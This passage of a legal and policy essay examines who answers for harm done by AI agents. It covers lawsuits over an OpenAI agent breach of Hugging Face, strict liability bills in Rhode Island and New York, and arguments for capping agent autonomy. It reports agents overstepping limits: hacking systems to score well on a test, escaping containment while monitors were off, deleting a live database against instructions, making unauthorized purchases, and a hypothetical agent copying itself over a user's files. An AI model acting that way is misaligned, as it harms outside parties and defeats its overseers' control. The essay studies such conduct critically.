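In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that Walters had embezzled money from a gun rights group. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She found that a reader in the journalist's position, who had seen ChatGPT's warnings about errors, would not have taken the accusation as fact. She also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, because it had worked to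 reduce errors and had warned users about them. Walters had also lost nothing, because the journalist checked the story and never published it.

The finding about carelessness could leave other victims without compensation. If an employer had believed the accusation and fired Walters, he might still have been unable to show that OpenAI was careless. But Walters had no loss to compensate, so his case is weak evidence of a liability gap.

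In September 2025, a Hamburg court issued an interim order requiring xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about how the campaign group Campact is funded. The court treated Grok's output as xAI's own statement. German law doesn't require proof of carelessness for such orders, so these orders are easier to win than damages.

### Shopping agents and deleted data

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) describes the dispute as one over agents disguised as human users. Perplexity responded publicly that an agent working for a customer has the same permission as the customer.

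In March 2026, a district judge sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of customers' accounts. She reasoned that the customers had given permission but Amazon had not. On 5 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on its claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as The Indian Express reported, but it did not make a final decision.

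The ruling has little bearing on misalignment, because the agent was doing roughly what its users had asked. It probably doesn't help OpenAI much either, because nobody had lent its agents the credentials they used at Hugging Face. The harder case would be an agent that logs in with its user's permission and then does something the user never wanted. If that permission is enough to make the access authorized, the website's owner may have no hacking claim and would have to rely on contract or negligence.

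Unauthorized purchases and deletions by AI agents have made news but don't seem to have led to court rulings. In February 2025, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs for a *Washington Post* columnist who had only asked it to find cheap ones. That July, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database after he told it not to change anything. Replit's chief executive apologized and offered a refund. A refund costs much less than a lawsuit, so the lack of rulings is not evidence that nobody would be liable.

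### The response to the Hugging Face breach

Before anyone sued, 15 state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman on 3 August 2026. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show they were safe. They claimed that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer protection and data privacy statutes (MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026)).

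The letter probably mattered most for preserving evidence. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reports that the attorneys general warned that a court could penalize OpenAI if it failed to keep relevant records and litigation followed. The letter was not a lawsuit and could not force OpenAI to stop testing. Alabama, one of the 15 states, followed it with a subpoena on 24 August.

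The table lists the main suits and motions pending in mid-November 2026. The first two are mainly about escaped agents. The nonprofits' suit combines such incidents with predictions of catastrophe, and the others arose from harm to ChatGPT's users.

| Who is asking, and when | Main legal basis or subject | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), 29 September | Unfair competition | An order against unauthorized access |
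| California, 16 November | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Orders, penalties, and the return of money and profits |
| Four nonprofits, 12 November | Unfair competition | A halt to new models at five developers |
| Florida, 28 September, in a suit filed in June | Deceptive practices, negligence, product defects and public nuisance | No new models without outside approval |
| Eight other states, October | Harm to ChatGPT's users | Penalties, and limits on self-improving models |

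### LASST's suit

LASST, a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The suit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm by its rogue systems, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). Hugging Face is not a party, and LASST does not seek damages.

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law, so LASST can rely on Penal Code section 502, the state's hacking statute. LASST could not sue under section 502 directly, because only the owner or lessee of the computer or data may do so.

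This route still requires proof of knowledge. Lotz reports that LASST alleges OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". There is little public evidence for that allegation.

LASST's claim that the practice was unfair may therefore be stronger. Under one common test, California courts weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, which does not require proof that anyone knew about the break-in. LASST argues that OpenAI makes other people bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions, and cites an open letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organizations to make cyber defence an immediate priority.

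To sue under this law, a private plaintiff like LASST must also show that it lost money or property. LASST says it diverted staff and money to deal with the breach. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a loss, but not time spent on the lawsuit. That distinction could weaken LASST's claim, because its main work is legal advocacy. If OpenAI wins on this point, the court will not decide whether the company was responsible for its agents.

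OpenAI told the press that the breach was "a serious incident" but that the suit was "completely without merit". It did not say which part of the claim it thought was wrong.

Even if LASST wins, little might change. It wants an order that bars OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorization or causing such access. Section 502 already prohibits this, so the order would mainly add the threat of punishment for contempt of court. OpenAI could also lose control of its agents again without breaking the order, if nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing. LASST also wants an order against unfair practices that threaten the public with serious harm. That order would cover more but would be harder to enforce unless the judge specified which safeguards OpenAI had to use.

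### California's suit

California alleges in its unfair competition claim that OpenAI's agents entered other people's systems without permission and that the company misled the public about the safety of its testing. The state doesn't have to show that it lost anything, and it can seek penalties that a private plaintiff cannot.

The allegation about misleading statements may be the easier one to prove. The court could compare what OpenAI told the public about its monitoring with what it did, and would not have to decide whether anyone foresaw the attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not run some of its usual monitors during the July tests. The state would still need to identify public statements that promised such monitoring for tests like these.

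International Business Times UK reports that the state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If each of the 80 losses of control that the state alleges counted as one violation, the two named OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 in total (80 × 2 × $2,500), a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. But courts can also count misleading statements as violations, and a company may make the same statement to many people. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

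The other claim is public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as the use of a road. The interference must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held that former makers of lead paint had to pay to remove it from older homes, because they had promoted the paint for indoor use despite knowing its danger. Similarly, California wants a judge to make OpenAI remove the danger from its testing. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that this would include monitoring systems and secure test environments.

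The comparison with lead paint is imperfect because the paint was still on people's walls, whereas the attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July and affected a small number of companies. California therefore has to present the testing itself as a continuing danger. The 80 alleged losses of control would help a great deal, as would the other intrusions it describes, including one into Australian government websites in June. Some courts are also wary of using nuisance law against modern products. Oklahoma's Supreme Court, for example, threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021.

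Besides complaining that the state had singled it out, OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. If the court believes this, it may see less need for an order, because California courts normally order a company to stop something only if it is likely to happen again.

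The two sides also disagree about how well OpenAI has cooperated with the investigation. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively and would continue to do so. The outcome could matter a lot, because OpenAI holds much of the evidence about who knew what.

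### Requests to halt development

The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI have asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models, a much broader demand than better test environments. Like LASST, they rely on the Unfair Competition Law and say they had to divert resources from other work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. A lawyer from LASST also represents them.

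The Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other groups begin their complaint with four incidents besides the Hugging Face breach. They allege that agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. The news reports they cite attribute the first two to OpenAI and the last two to Anthropic. A judge would want evidence against each company before stopping its work, so these incidents do little to support an order against Google, Meta or SpaceX.

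Judges also usually try to fit an order to the wrong the plaintiff has proved. If the wrong is unauthorized access, secure test environments might prevent it without halting development. The nonprofits respond that the companies know of "no reliable method to control their AI systems" (quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*). To win a halt, they would probably have to persuade the judge that containment can't work, which is much harder than proving that OpenAI's containment failed in July. Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond.

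Florida made its request in an existing case. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, before the Hugging Face breach, accuses OpenAI and Altman of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming its users. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but a judge there sent it back. On 28 September, the state asked for a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval.

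Florida argues that OpenAI has publicly endorsed the kind of order the state is requesting. Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that humans could keep them under control, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models, and that it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". The distinction is fair, since a company can support a rule that binds its competitors too without agreeing to stop alone.

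The request also has two serious weaknesses. Florida's original claims are about what ChatGPT does to its users, and a ban on training new models would not directly change the version they use now. Tom's Hardware notes that the law Florida relies on allows orders effective "throughout the state", so a Florida judge may be unable to control training elsewhere. Hindustan Times reported that the motion was still pending in mid-November.

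The eight states that sued in October want OpenAI to stop developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. This condition would amount to a ban on developing them if nobody can yet ensure that.

### Why Hugging Face is not suing

None of these suits would compensate Hugging Face. LASST and the nonprofits could not win damages because the Unfair Competition Law lets private plaintiffs obtain only court orders and the return of money or property. California wants OpenAI to return what it gained through unfair competition, but the break-in brought OpenAI no payment from Hugging Face. Any civil penalties would go to public funds. The plaintiffs are also mostly trying to prevent future harm, and a court order serves that purpose better than payment for a breach that has ended.

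Hugging Face could seek damages itself. Under section 502, damages would include the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder had altered its systems or data, which was probably a large part of its expense. The court could also award legal fees. Hugging Face would still have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, or sue for negligence instead.

Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, has said he has no plans to sue, and is not known to have given a reason. But in a CBS interview in August, he said he feared that attacks by agents whose creators are not accountable for them would spread, according to The Indian Express.

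Hugging Face may have decided not to sue because the known harm to customers was small and a lawsuit would be slow and expensive. OpenAI's lawyers could also demand documents about Hugging Face's own security and argue that it was partly at fault. The two companies worked together to resolve the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*, and a lawsuit might damage that relationship. They could also have reached a private settlement, though neither has announced one. Section 502 allows three years to sue, so Hugging Face can still change its mind.

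Hugging Face may therefore bear its own losses, but this is not clear evidence of a liability gap, because a victim can choose not to sue even when the law would uphold its claim. The breach would be better evidence of a gap if Hugging Face had decided that its claims were too hard to prove, but nobody outside the company knows whether it did.

### Whether the cases support Matthias's prediction

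Plaintiffs in these cases have easily found someone to sue, although Matthias expected learning machines to cause harm for which nobody could justly be held responsible. Air Canada denied responsibility for what its chatbot said and lost. Walters lost because the person who read ChatGPT's accusation did not believe it, OpenAI had taken precautions, and he had suffered no harm, not because ChatGPT had written the accusation by itself. OpenAI has not publicly argued that its agents, rather than the company, should be held responsible for the breach, and California's AB 316 would stop it from using their autonomy as a defence.

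The cases are much less informative about personal blame. Florida has sued Altman as an individual, alleging that he personally chose which ChatGPT features to launch, but that claim is not about the breach. California's suit names two OpenAI entities and allows for up to 100 defendants whom the state has not yet identified. If California wins against the company alone, the public may never learn which employees, if any, deserved blame for restarting the tests in July.

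Lawsuits are also a biased sample of the harm that agents do. People usually sue when they know who harmed them and the defendant can pay, as was the case with Air Canada and OpenAI. If an anonymous operator's agent had broken into a small shop's computers, the shop would probably have had nobody to sue, and there would be no court decision to count.

The plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege that the company ignored warnings and left off safeguards. Those are ordinary human failings, so the suits don't test the strongest version of the gap argument either. No known case yet involves a developer that tested its agent carefully, contained it well and still missed a hidden goal.

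## Whether developers should answer for goals they did not intend

When a developer tests its agent carefully but still misses a hidden goal, it is unclear who has to pay for the resulting harm. Wang and Godoy report in *Anthropic affirme que les agents d'IA incontrôlés représentent un risque juridique incertain* that Anthropic has told investors it is unsettled whether agents' acts fall under strict liability or negligence. The difference matters to the teacher whose photographs a flight-booking agent wiped to make room for a copy of itself. If the developer took every reasonable precaution, she could recover her loss under strict liability but not in negligence. Two states have considered bills that would settle the question.

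### Why the developer rather than the stranger

The developer created the risk by training the agent and earns money from the agent's work. If the teacher bears her own loss, she in effect subsidizes the developer and the travellers who got cheaper bookings. If the developer pays instead, it can raise its prices to cover the cost, so the people who benefit from the agent also pay for the damage.

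Profiting from a risk is not usually enough to make someone liable, though. A delivery company whose careful driver hits another car normally owes nothing. The legal scholar George Fletcher offered an explanation in 1972. Drivers expose one another to similar risks, whereas a pilot exposes people on the ground to a risk that they do not impose on him. Fletcher thought it fair to make people pay for harm from one-sided risks like the pilot's, even when they were not at fault. The teacher is like someone on the ground, because she ran no agent that might have wiped the developer's files. This argument would weaken if nearly everyone ran equally dangerous agents.

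The teacher also never accepted the risk. Herbosch contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous car with a patient whose hospital uses AI without the patient's knowledge. The driver can read the warnings or buy a different car, but the patient can't. The travel company that bought the booking agent is more like the driver, and it can negotiate with the developer over who bears which losses.

The developer is also usually in the best position to reduce the risk, because it decides what behavior to reward in training, how long to test the model and when to release it. Interface notes that strict liability suits cases where it is clear who should answer for a harm but very hard for the victim to prove carelessness. Hidden goals fit this description well, since the developer holds the model, the training records and most of the expertise.

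### Whether liability can deter what nobody foresaw

Developers can take many precautions against harmful goals they have not imagined. They can limit which systems their agents can reach, monitor the agents while they work, run fewer of them or delay a release. Making developers pay for the harm such goals cause could therefore encourage precautions, even if it may seem unfair. Developers also know about the general danger, as Anthropic's warnings to investors show.

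Strict liability can also encourage precautions that negligence law does not. Suppose a developer has done everything a court would require, and its agents still cause strangers $30 million of harm a year. Research into detecting hidden goals would cost $10 million a year and would probably halve the harm, saving $15 million. Under Judge Hand's formula, the developer should probably do the research. But a victim could rarely prove that research nobody has done would have succeeded, so under negligence law the developer would probably spend $10 million and save itself nothing. Under strict liability it would pay for the harm, so the research would leave it $5 million a year better off.

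The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity people do. If one use of the agents earns the developer $20 million and causes $30 million of harm each year, a careful developer would continue under negligence law, because it keeps the profit and strangers bear the harm. Under strict liability, it would have to make that use safer or give it up.

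In a letter to Rhode Island legislators, Gilrein (2026), regional director of the trade group TechNet, argues against strict liability, saying that liability regardless of care "removes the incentive for investment in safety measures". That is mostly wrong, because a developer that pays for every harm saves money whenever it prevents one. But under negligence law, a developer that meets the standard of care owes nothing, and some companies may respond more to that than to a gradual saving. Strict liability also deters less when a harm is too large for the developer to pay for.

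If a goal was so strange that no general precaution would have helped, the only thing liability could discourage is releasing capable agents at all. The case for making the developer pay then depends mainly on fairness, and it is less convincing to anyone who thinks people should pay only for what they could have avoided.

### Choices by users and deployers

Deployers also profit from an agent and decide how to use it. Chenevert (2026), chairman of the Rhode Island Business Coalition, which represents 6,280 businesses, argued in a letter for the coalition that deployers are often best placed to understand and manage the risks. He also argued that whoever controls a step in an AI model's development should be responsible for that step.

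This is a good reason to hold the travel company liable if it gave the agent a password to everything it owned. But it hardly justifies excusing the developer, who controls training, when the harm came from a goal the agent learned there. The travel company could not have seen that goal or removed it.

Interface's comparison with self-driving cars suggests how responsibility might move between developer and deployer. A car can hand control back to the person inside if it gives them enough time and warning. An agent could similarly stop and ask its deployer before taking an unusual step. The deployer would deserve a share of the liability if it approved the step without reading the request, but not if it never received one.

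Open-source models are a harder case. Gilrein objects that a developer could be liable for a stranger's use of a model it had published, even though it neither knew about that use nor had any control over it. But the developer chose to give up control, and it could have tested the model longer before publishing it. If somebody else introduced the goal by retraining the model, though, that person seems a much fairer defendant.

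### Small developers and useful work

Heavy liability may also favour large companies. OpenAI could absorb a $20 million judgment that would bankrupt a start-up, and a start-up may pay more for insurance because it has a shorter record. If small developers leave the market, the remaining companies face less competition.

Legislators could exempt developers below a certain size, but their victims would then have to prove carelessness. A person whose files are gone has lost just as much whether a large or a small company trained the agent. Compulsory insurance would be fairer to victims, if small developers could afford it. Gilrein, however, doubts that companies could predict or insure against liability as broad as Rhode Island proposed.

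A more serious objection is that liability could discourage useful work. One difficulty Herbosch identifies is that many of AI's benefits may go to people other than those who pay for it. Suppose an agent that checks prescriptions saves patients $40 million a year, earns its developer $5 million and causes $8 million of harm to strangers. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $3 million a year and might withdraw the agent, even though it does far more good than harm.

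The developer could instead raise its price, and hospitals would probably pay another $3 million if they benefited from the improved safety. That doesn't work for useful activities with no paying customer, such as publishing a free model for researchers. A government that wants more of these activities could subsidize them, which spreads the cost across all taxpayers instead of leaving it with the people who are hurt.

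Chenevert also fears that Rhode Island could lose access to the most advanced models. This is a realistic concern for a small state acting alone, since a developer could refuse to sell there, but it is a reason for federal law rather than for making victims bear the losses. Rose (2026), a Rhode Island resident who supported the state's bill, rejected the idea that courts should be lenient with AI because the industry is new. He thought its newness and risks were reasons to be stricter.

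### The nightclub bouncer

One way to make companies pay would be to extend vicarious liability to AI agents, as if they were employees. Weil argues that if a human employee of OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would be liable.

Weil tests this idea by comparing an agent to a nightclub bouncer. The club is liable if the bouncer breaks a customer's arm by handling him too roughly at the door, because the bouncer was doing his job badly, but not if he leaves the door to assault a romantic rival, because he was then acting for his own reasons.

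The agents that attacked Hugging Face resemble the rough bouncer. They used forbidden means, but they were trying to do well on the test OpenAI gave them, so OpenAI would probably be liable. The booking agent is more like the jealous bouncer. Copying itself onto the teacher's computer did nothing for any traveller, so her claim could fail even if the law treated the agent as an employee.

There are good reasons to excuse the nightclub in the second case. It did not make the bouncer jealous, it had no control over his private life, and the victim can sue the bouncer himself. None of these reasons excuses the booking agent's developer, because the developer's training produced the goal, the agent has no private life, and the teacher cannot sue the agent.

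The employee rule would therefore excuse companies in the worst case. An agent pursuing only its assigned task has some reason to stop once the task is done, whereas an agent with a goal of its own may keep going and do much more damage. The rule would give companies a perverse incentive to argue that their agents were badly misaligned. Courts would also have to decide what goal the agent was pursuing, which investigators could not fully establish at Hugging Face even with the agents' written reasoning.

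Not all courts draw the line where Weil does. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a Coast Guard sailor returned to his ship drunk and opened valves that flooded the dock holding it. A federal appeals court held the government liable even though the sailor was not trying to do his job, because such damage was a typical risk of having a crew come and go across the dock. If courts viewed hidden goals as a typical risk of using agents, the teacher might win. The UK Supreme Court took a narrower view in a 2020 case about the supermarket chain Morrisons. An auditor had published the payroll details of almost 100,000 colleagues, and the court held that Morrisons was not liable because he was pursuing a personal vendetta.

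The employee rule also makes it unclear which company would pay. OpenAI was both developer and deployer in July 2026, but the booking agent worked for the travel company. If the employer is whoever gives the instructions, the travel company would be liable for the agent's rough methods and the developer might owe nothing.

### Strict liability for a dangerous activity

Weil would avoid these problems by adding the development of advanced AI to the activities that carry strict liability, such as blasting, crop dusting and keeping wild animals. The keeper of an escaped tiger can't avoid paying by showing that the cage was well built or that the tiger was pursuing something the keeper never wanted. Similarly, the developer would pay if its agent caused the kind of harm that makes advanced AI dangerous. A break-in probably counts, whether the agent's goal was to pass a test or to copy itself.

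American courts could adopt this strict liability rule without new legislation. They mainly ask whether an activity is very dangerous even when people take reasonable care, and whether it is uncommon. Training the most advanced models seems to count as uncommon because few companies do it, although millions of people use the models. Gilrein objects that strict liability is for inherently dangerous activities, not for general-purpose technology used across the economy. That objection fits an email assistant well, but it is much weaker for a model that its developer is testing for its ability to hack.

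Weil's main evidence for the first condition, that the danger survives reasonable care, is that OpenAI's precautions failed even though they were "not obviously careless". OpenAI had forbidden such conduct, trained its models to obey and isolated the test. But the earlier escapes and missing monitors make ordinary carelessness a plausible explanation too, so the breach is weaker evidence than he thought. The strongest support for his rule is still a hypothetical example like the teacher's, in which careful testing fails.

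### The Rhode Island and New York bills

Bills in Rhode Island and New York would have written a similar rule into statute. Under either bill, a court would follow roughly these steps:

1. It would ask whether the agent's conduct would have been negligence, an intentional wrong or a crime if a sane adult had done it.
2. If so, it would ask whether the conduct caused the injury.
3. It would then look at the user and at any company that modified the model or built software around it. If one of them intended the conduct, the bill's strict liability would not apply, and the victim would have to rely on ordinary claims.
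4. If none of them was responsible in the way the bill describes, the developer would have to pay, however careful it had been.

The teacher would probably win under both bills. A person who broke into her computer and wiped her photographs would have committed a wrong, and the travel company neither intended nor could have expected it. She would not have to show what the agent was trying to achieve. What's Up Newp (2025) quotes Victoria Gu, a Rhode Island senator who sponsored an earlier version, saying the bill was about an AI system that "does something harmful that the user never intended".

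The developer would not be liable for every disappointing result. It would have a defence if an agent that reads scans missed a tumour that a competent radiologist would also have missed, or if an agent merely performed worse than its user expected, for example by failing to find the cheapest flight.

The table compares the Rhode Island General Assembly's H 8052, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), with the New York State Assembly's A8833, the *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

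| | Rhode Island H 8052 | New York A8833 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any AI system | Models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, at a cost above $100 million |
| Who can claim | Anyone injured | Only those who were not using the model |
| What the user and intermediaries must not have done | Intended the conduct or caused it through negligence | Intended the conduct or been able to reasonably anticipate it |
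| Effect of the developer's defences | They end all liability, including for negligence | They end strict liability only |
| Claims excluded | Defamation | Defamation |

New York's third condition could leave a growing responsibility gap. As reports of misbehaving agents accumulate, more deployers will be able to anticipate misconduct. A deployer that anticipated misconduct and took sensible precautions would not be negligent, but the developer could also escape strict liability because the deployer had anticipated it. Rhode Island's wording avoids this gap because the developer is liable unless the deployer was at fault.

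Even in Rhode Island, a victim could go uncompensated if a negligent deployer had no money. The deployer's negligence would end the developer's strict liability, so the victim would have to prove that the developer was negligent too. Legislators could fix this by keeping the developer liable and letting it seek repayment from the deployer.

H 8052's defences are also very generous. A developer who carelessly releases an agent with a known fault could defeat even an ordinary negligence claim if the agent still performs as well as a careful human would. The bill might therefore leave some victims worse off than they are now, a problem New York's bill doesn't have.

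Both bills would let a court presume that an agent had the state of mind a human would have had in acting the same way. Gilrein calls this an unworkable fiction, because AI systems generate outputs from statistical patterns and have no intentions. But the presumption only helps decide who pays, and the developer could rebut it. Without such a rule, a developer could argue that a break-in was not an intentional wrong because nobody with a mind committed it.

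Gilrein's complaint about the definition of "developer" is stronger. H 8052 covers anyone who fine-tunes an existing model, which means training it on more data, and sets no minimum size. A student who adapted a free model could therefore face the same strict liability as OpenAI. An earlier version, Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), applied only to models above a threshold of computing power and cost.

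H 8052 would probably have made OpenAI pay for the Hugging Face breach whether or not it had been careful. Because OpenAI was both the user and the developer, it would have owed damages for negligence if it had been careless and been strictly liable otherwise. Under A8833, it could have argued that, as the user, it was able to anticipate the conduct. That would defeat strict liability, but it would be awkward to argue while also denying negligence.

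Neither bill has become law. A Rhode Island House committee recommended holding H 8052 for further study on 26 March 2026, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026), which often ends a bill's progress there. A 2025 Senate version died that June, according to BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025). BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025) lists the New York bill's last action as referral to an Assembly committee on 7 January 2026. New York's legislature adjourned in early June after focusing more on uses of AI than on developers, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026).

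### Ferguson and the innocent user

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), thinks existing laws should come first. At an event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he said he would resist describing agents as having "wills and desires of their own", according to Reuters' *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*. He regards agents as tools and sees no reason to ask what should happen to a tool that does what someone told it to do.

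News outlets differed on whom he meant. Reuters took him to mean the developers who instruct agents, while Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, referred to human operators. The distinction does not matter for the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI both made the agents and told them what to do, but it could determine which company is liable when one makes an agent and another uses it.

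Ferguson also said that audit trails had shown supposedly uncontrollable systems carrying out their instructions. That is only partly true of the Hugging Face breach, because the agents were pursuing the task OpenAI gave them but using methods its instructions prohibited. It would be false of an agent with an unintended goal, since nobody would have told it to pursue that goal.

Ferguson seems to recognize the difficulty. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that he expected new questions when a tool behaves unexpectedly, and asked whether an innocent user should be responsible for the result. If not, either the developer or the victim has to bear the loss. Negligence law leaves it with the victim when the developer was careful, so his doubt is a reason to consider something like the two states' bills, although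 he does not think it is time for new laws.

Ferguson's position on agents is compatible with his earlier record, which might suggest more sympathy for developers. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson opposed an FTC penalty against Rytr, whose writing tool customers could use to produce fake reviews. Those customers would have chosen to deceive people, whereas nobody chooses what an agent with a hidden goal does, so its developer has no guilty user to blame.

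### Paying without being blamed

Strict liability would close the liability gap in the teacher's case but leave the responsibility gap open. She would receive her money, but the developer's staff might have done nothing wrong. Nor could they be blamed for the release if it was justified. Many people would accept payment without blame for lost photographs, much as they accept that a zoo should pay for an escape that no reasonable keeper could have prevented. After deaths, payment alone may not satisfy the families, as Vallor and Vierkant argue, but blaming an engineer who had been careful would only add an injustice.

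Strict liability could make it harder to learn whether a developer was actually at fault. If Hugging Face could collect damages without proving carelessness, its lawyers would have less reason to find out who decided to restart the tests in July and what they knew. OpenAI could pay the claim quickly and treat it as a cost of doing business. Legislators could prevent this by also requiring independent investigations of serious incidents, whether or not anyone sues, as governments do after plane crashes.

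## Whether the gap justifies legal limits on autonomy

Strict liability makes a developer pay after its agent has done harm. Some philosophers and engineers would rather prevent the harm by limiting what agents may do, or how long they may act, without human approval. Such a legal limit is an autonomy cap. One argument for caps starts from the responsibility gap:

1. It is wrong to deploy something that can do serious harm if nobody can fairly answer for what it does.
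2. Nobody can fairly answer for what a highly autonomous agent does.
3. The law should prevent serious wrongs of this sort.
4. So the law should limit how autonomous agents may be.

A simpler argument for legal limits on autonomy is that highly autonomous agents are dangerous, whoever answers for them. A law that made somebody answerable would close the responsibility gap but might leave the agents just as dangerous.

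### Sparrow's case against autonomous weapons

The argument from responsibility was first made about weapons. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagined an aircraft controlled by an AI system that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The system has not malfunctioned and has a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asked who should face the charge when an AI system is in control, and rejected each candidate.

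Programmers are responsible if they were negligent, but they may have warned the buyer that the weapon could choose the wrong targets, and the more autonomous it is, the less they can predict its choices. The commanding officer accepts some risk by using the weapon, as an artillery officer accepts that shells may go astray. Sparrow thought it would become unfair to blame the officer once the weapon really chose its own targets. The machine cannot suffer in a way that would count as punishment. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders do not control but are too young to bear full responsibility.

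Sparrow defended the first premise by arguing that armies owe their enemies at least enough respect to have someone answer for the decision to kill them, and that without such a person nobody could enforce the rules of war. He concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

His reasoning is hard to extend to commercial agents. Soldiers may lawfully kill, so having someone answer for each death is one of the few protections their enemies have. Companies have no such permission, and most of their agents have nothing to do with killing.

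Sparrow also accepted that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is responsible. He objected to weapons that *typically* make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. AI agents seem to leave nobody to blame only when a justified release turns out badly or careful testing misses a hidden goal. The Hugging Face breach is more like his case of the negligent programmer. OpenAI was also both programmer and commander, so it could not pass responsibility from one role to the other.

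Nine years later, in *Robots and respect*, Sparrow concluded that the criticisms he had reviewed did not rule out every use of autonomous weapons. He then looked for a different objection in just war theory.

### Mitchell and colleagues' case from risk

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, make a case that is almost entirely about danger. They worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked the following year. They divide AI systems into five levels:

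- a simple processor, whose output does not affect what the program does next
- a router, which chooses between paths that a programmer wrote
- a tool caller, which chooses a function and what to feed into it
- a multi-step agent, which decides what to do next and when to stop
- a fully autonomous agent, which writes and runs new code

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" opposes developing fully autonomous agents, but not less autonomous ones. It considers how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including safety, privacy and accuracy. Responsibility is not one of the 14, and the paper mentions it only in passing, when discussing autonomous weapons. Its reasons concern risk. Errors compound over many steps, an agent with access to a bank account could empty it, and an outsider could hijack an agent to steal secrets. An agent that writes its own code might also get around its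 developers' guardrails. The paper cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

This is a good reason to keep people in charge of missiles, but it does not show that the limit belongs at the fifth level. Coding agents write and run new code every day, so banning that would prohibit one of the most popular uses of AI. Mitchell and colleagues also describe full autonomy more narrowly, as running code "beyond predefined constraints", but a limit defined that way depends on what the constraints are. An agent that can write any program on a computer with no network connection may be safer than a fourth-level agent with only three fixed tools, if one of them transfers money.

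They also find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, although in their own comparison of levels of autonomy they credit it with automating complex processes completely. Their conclusion would be more convincing if they had argued that the risks outweigh this benefit.

### Whether the gap adds anything to the danger

Even if a company's chief executive publicly accepted the blame for anything its hacking agent did, few people would let the agent operate freely on the internet. Nor would many people want to restrict Matthias's learning lifts, even if nobody were to blame for a long wait. The danger seems to determine whether a legal limit on autonomy makes sense, rather than whether someone can be blamed.

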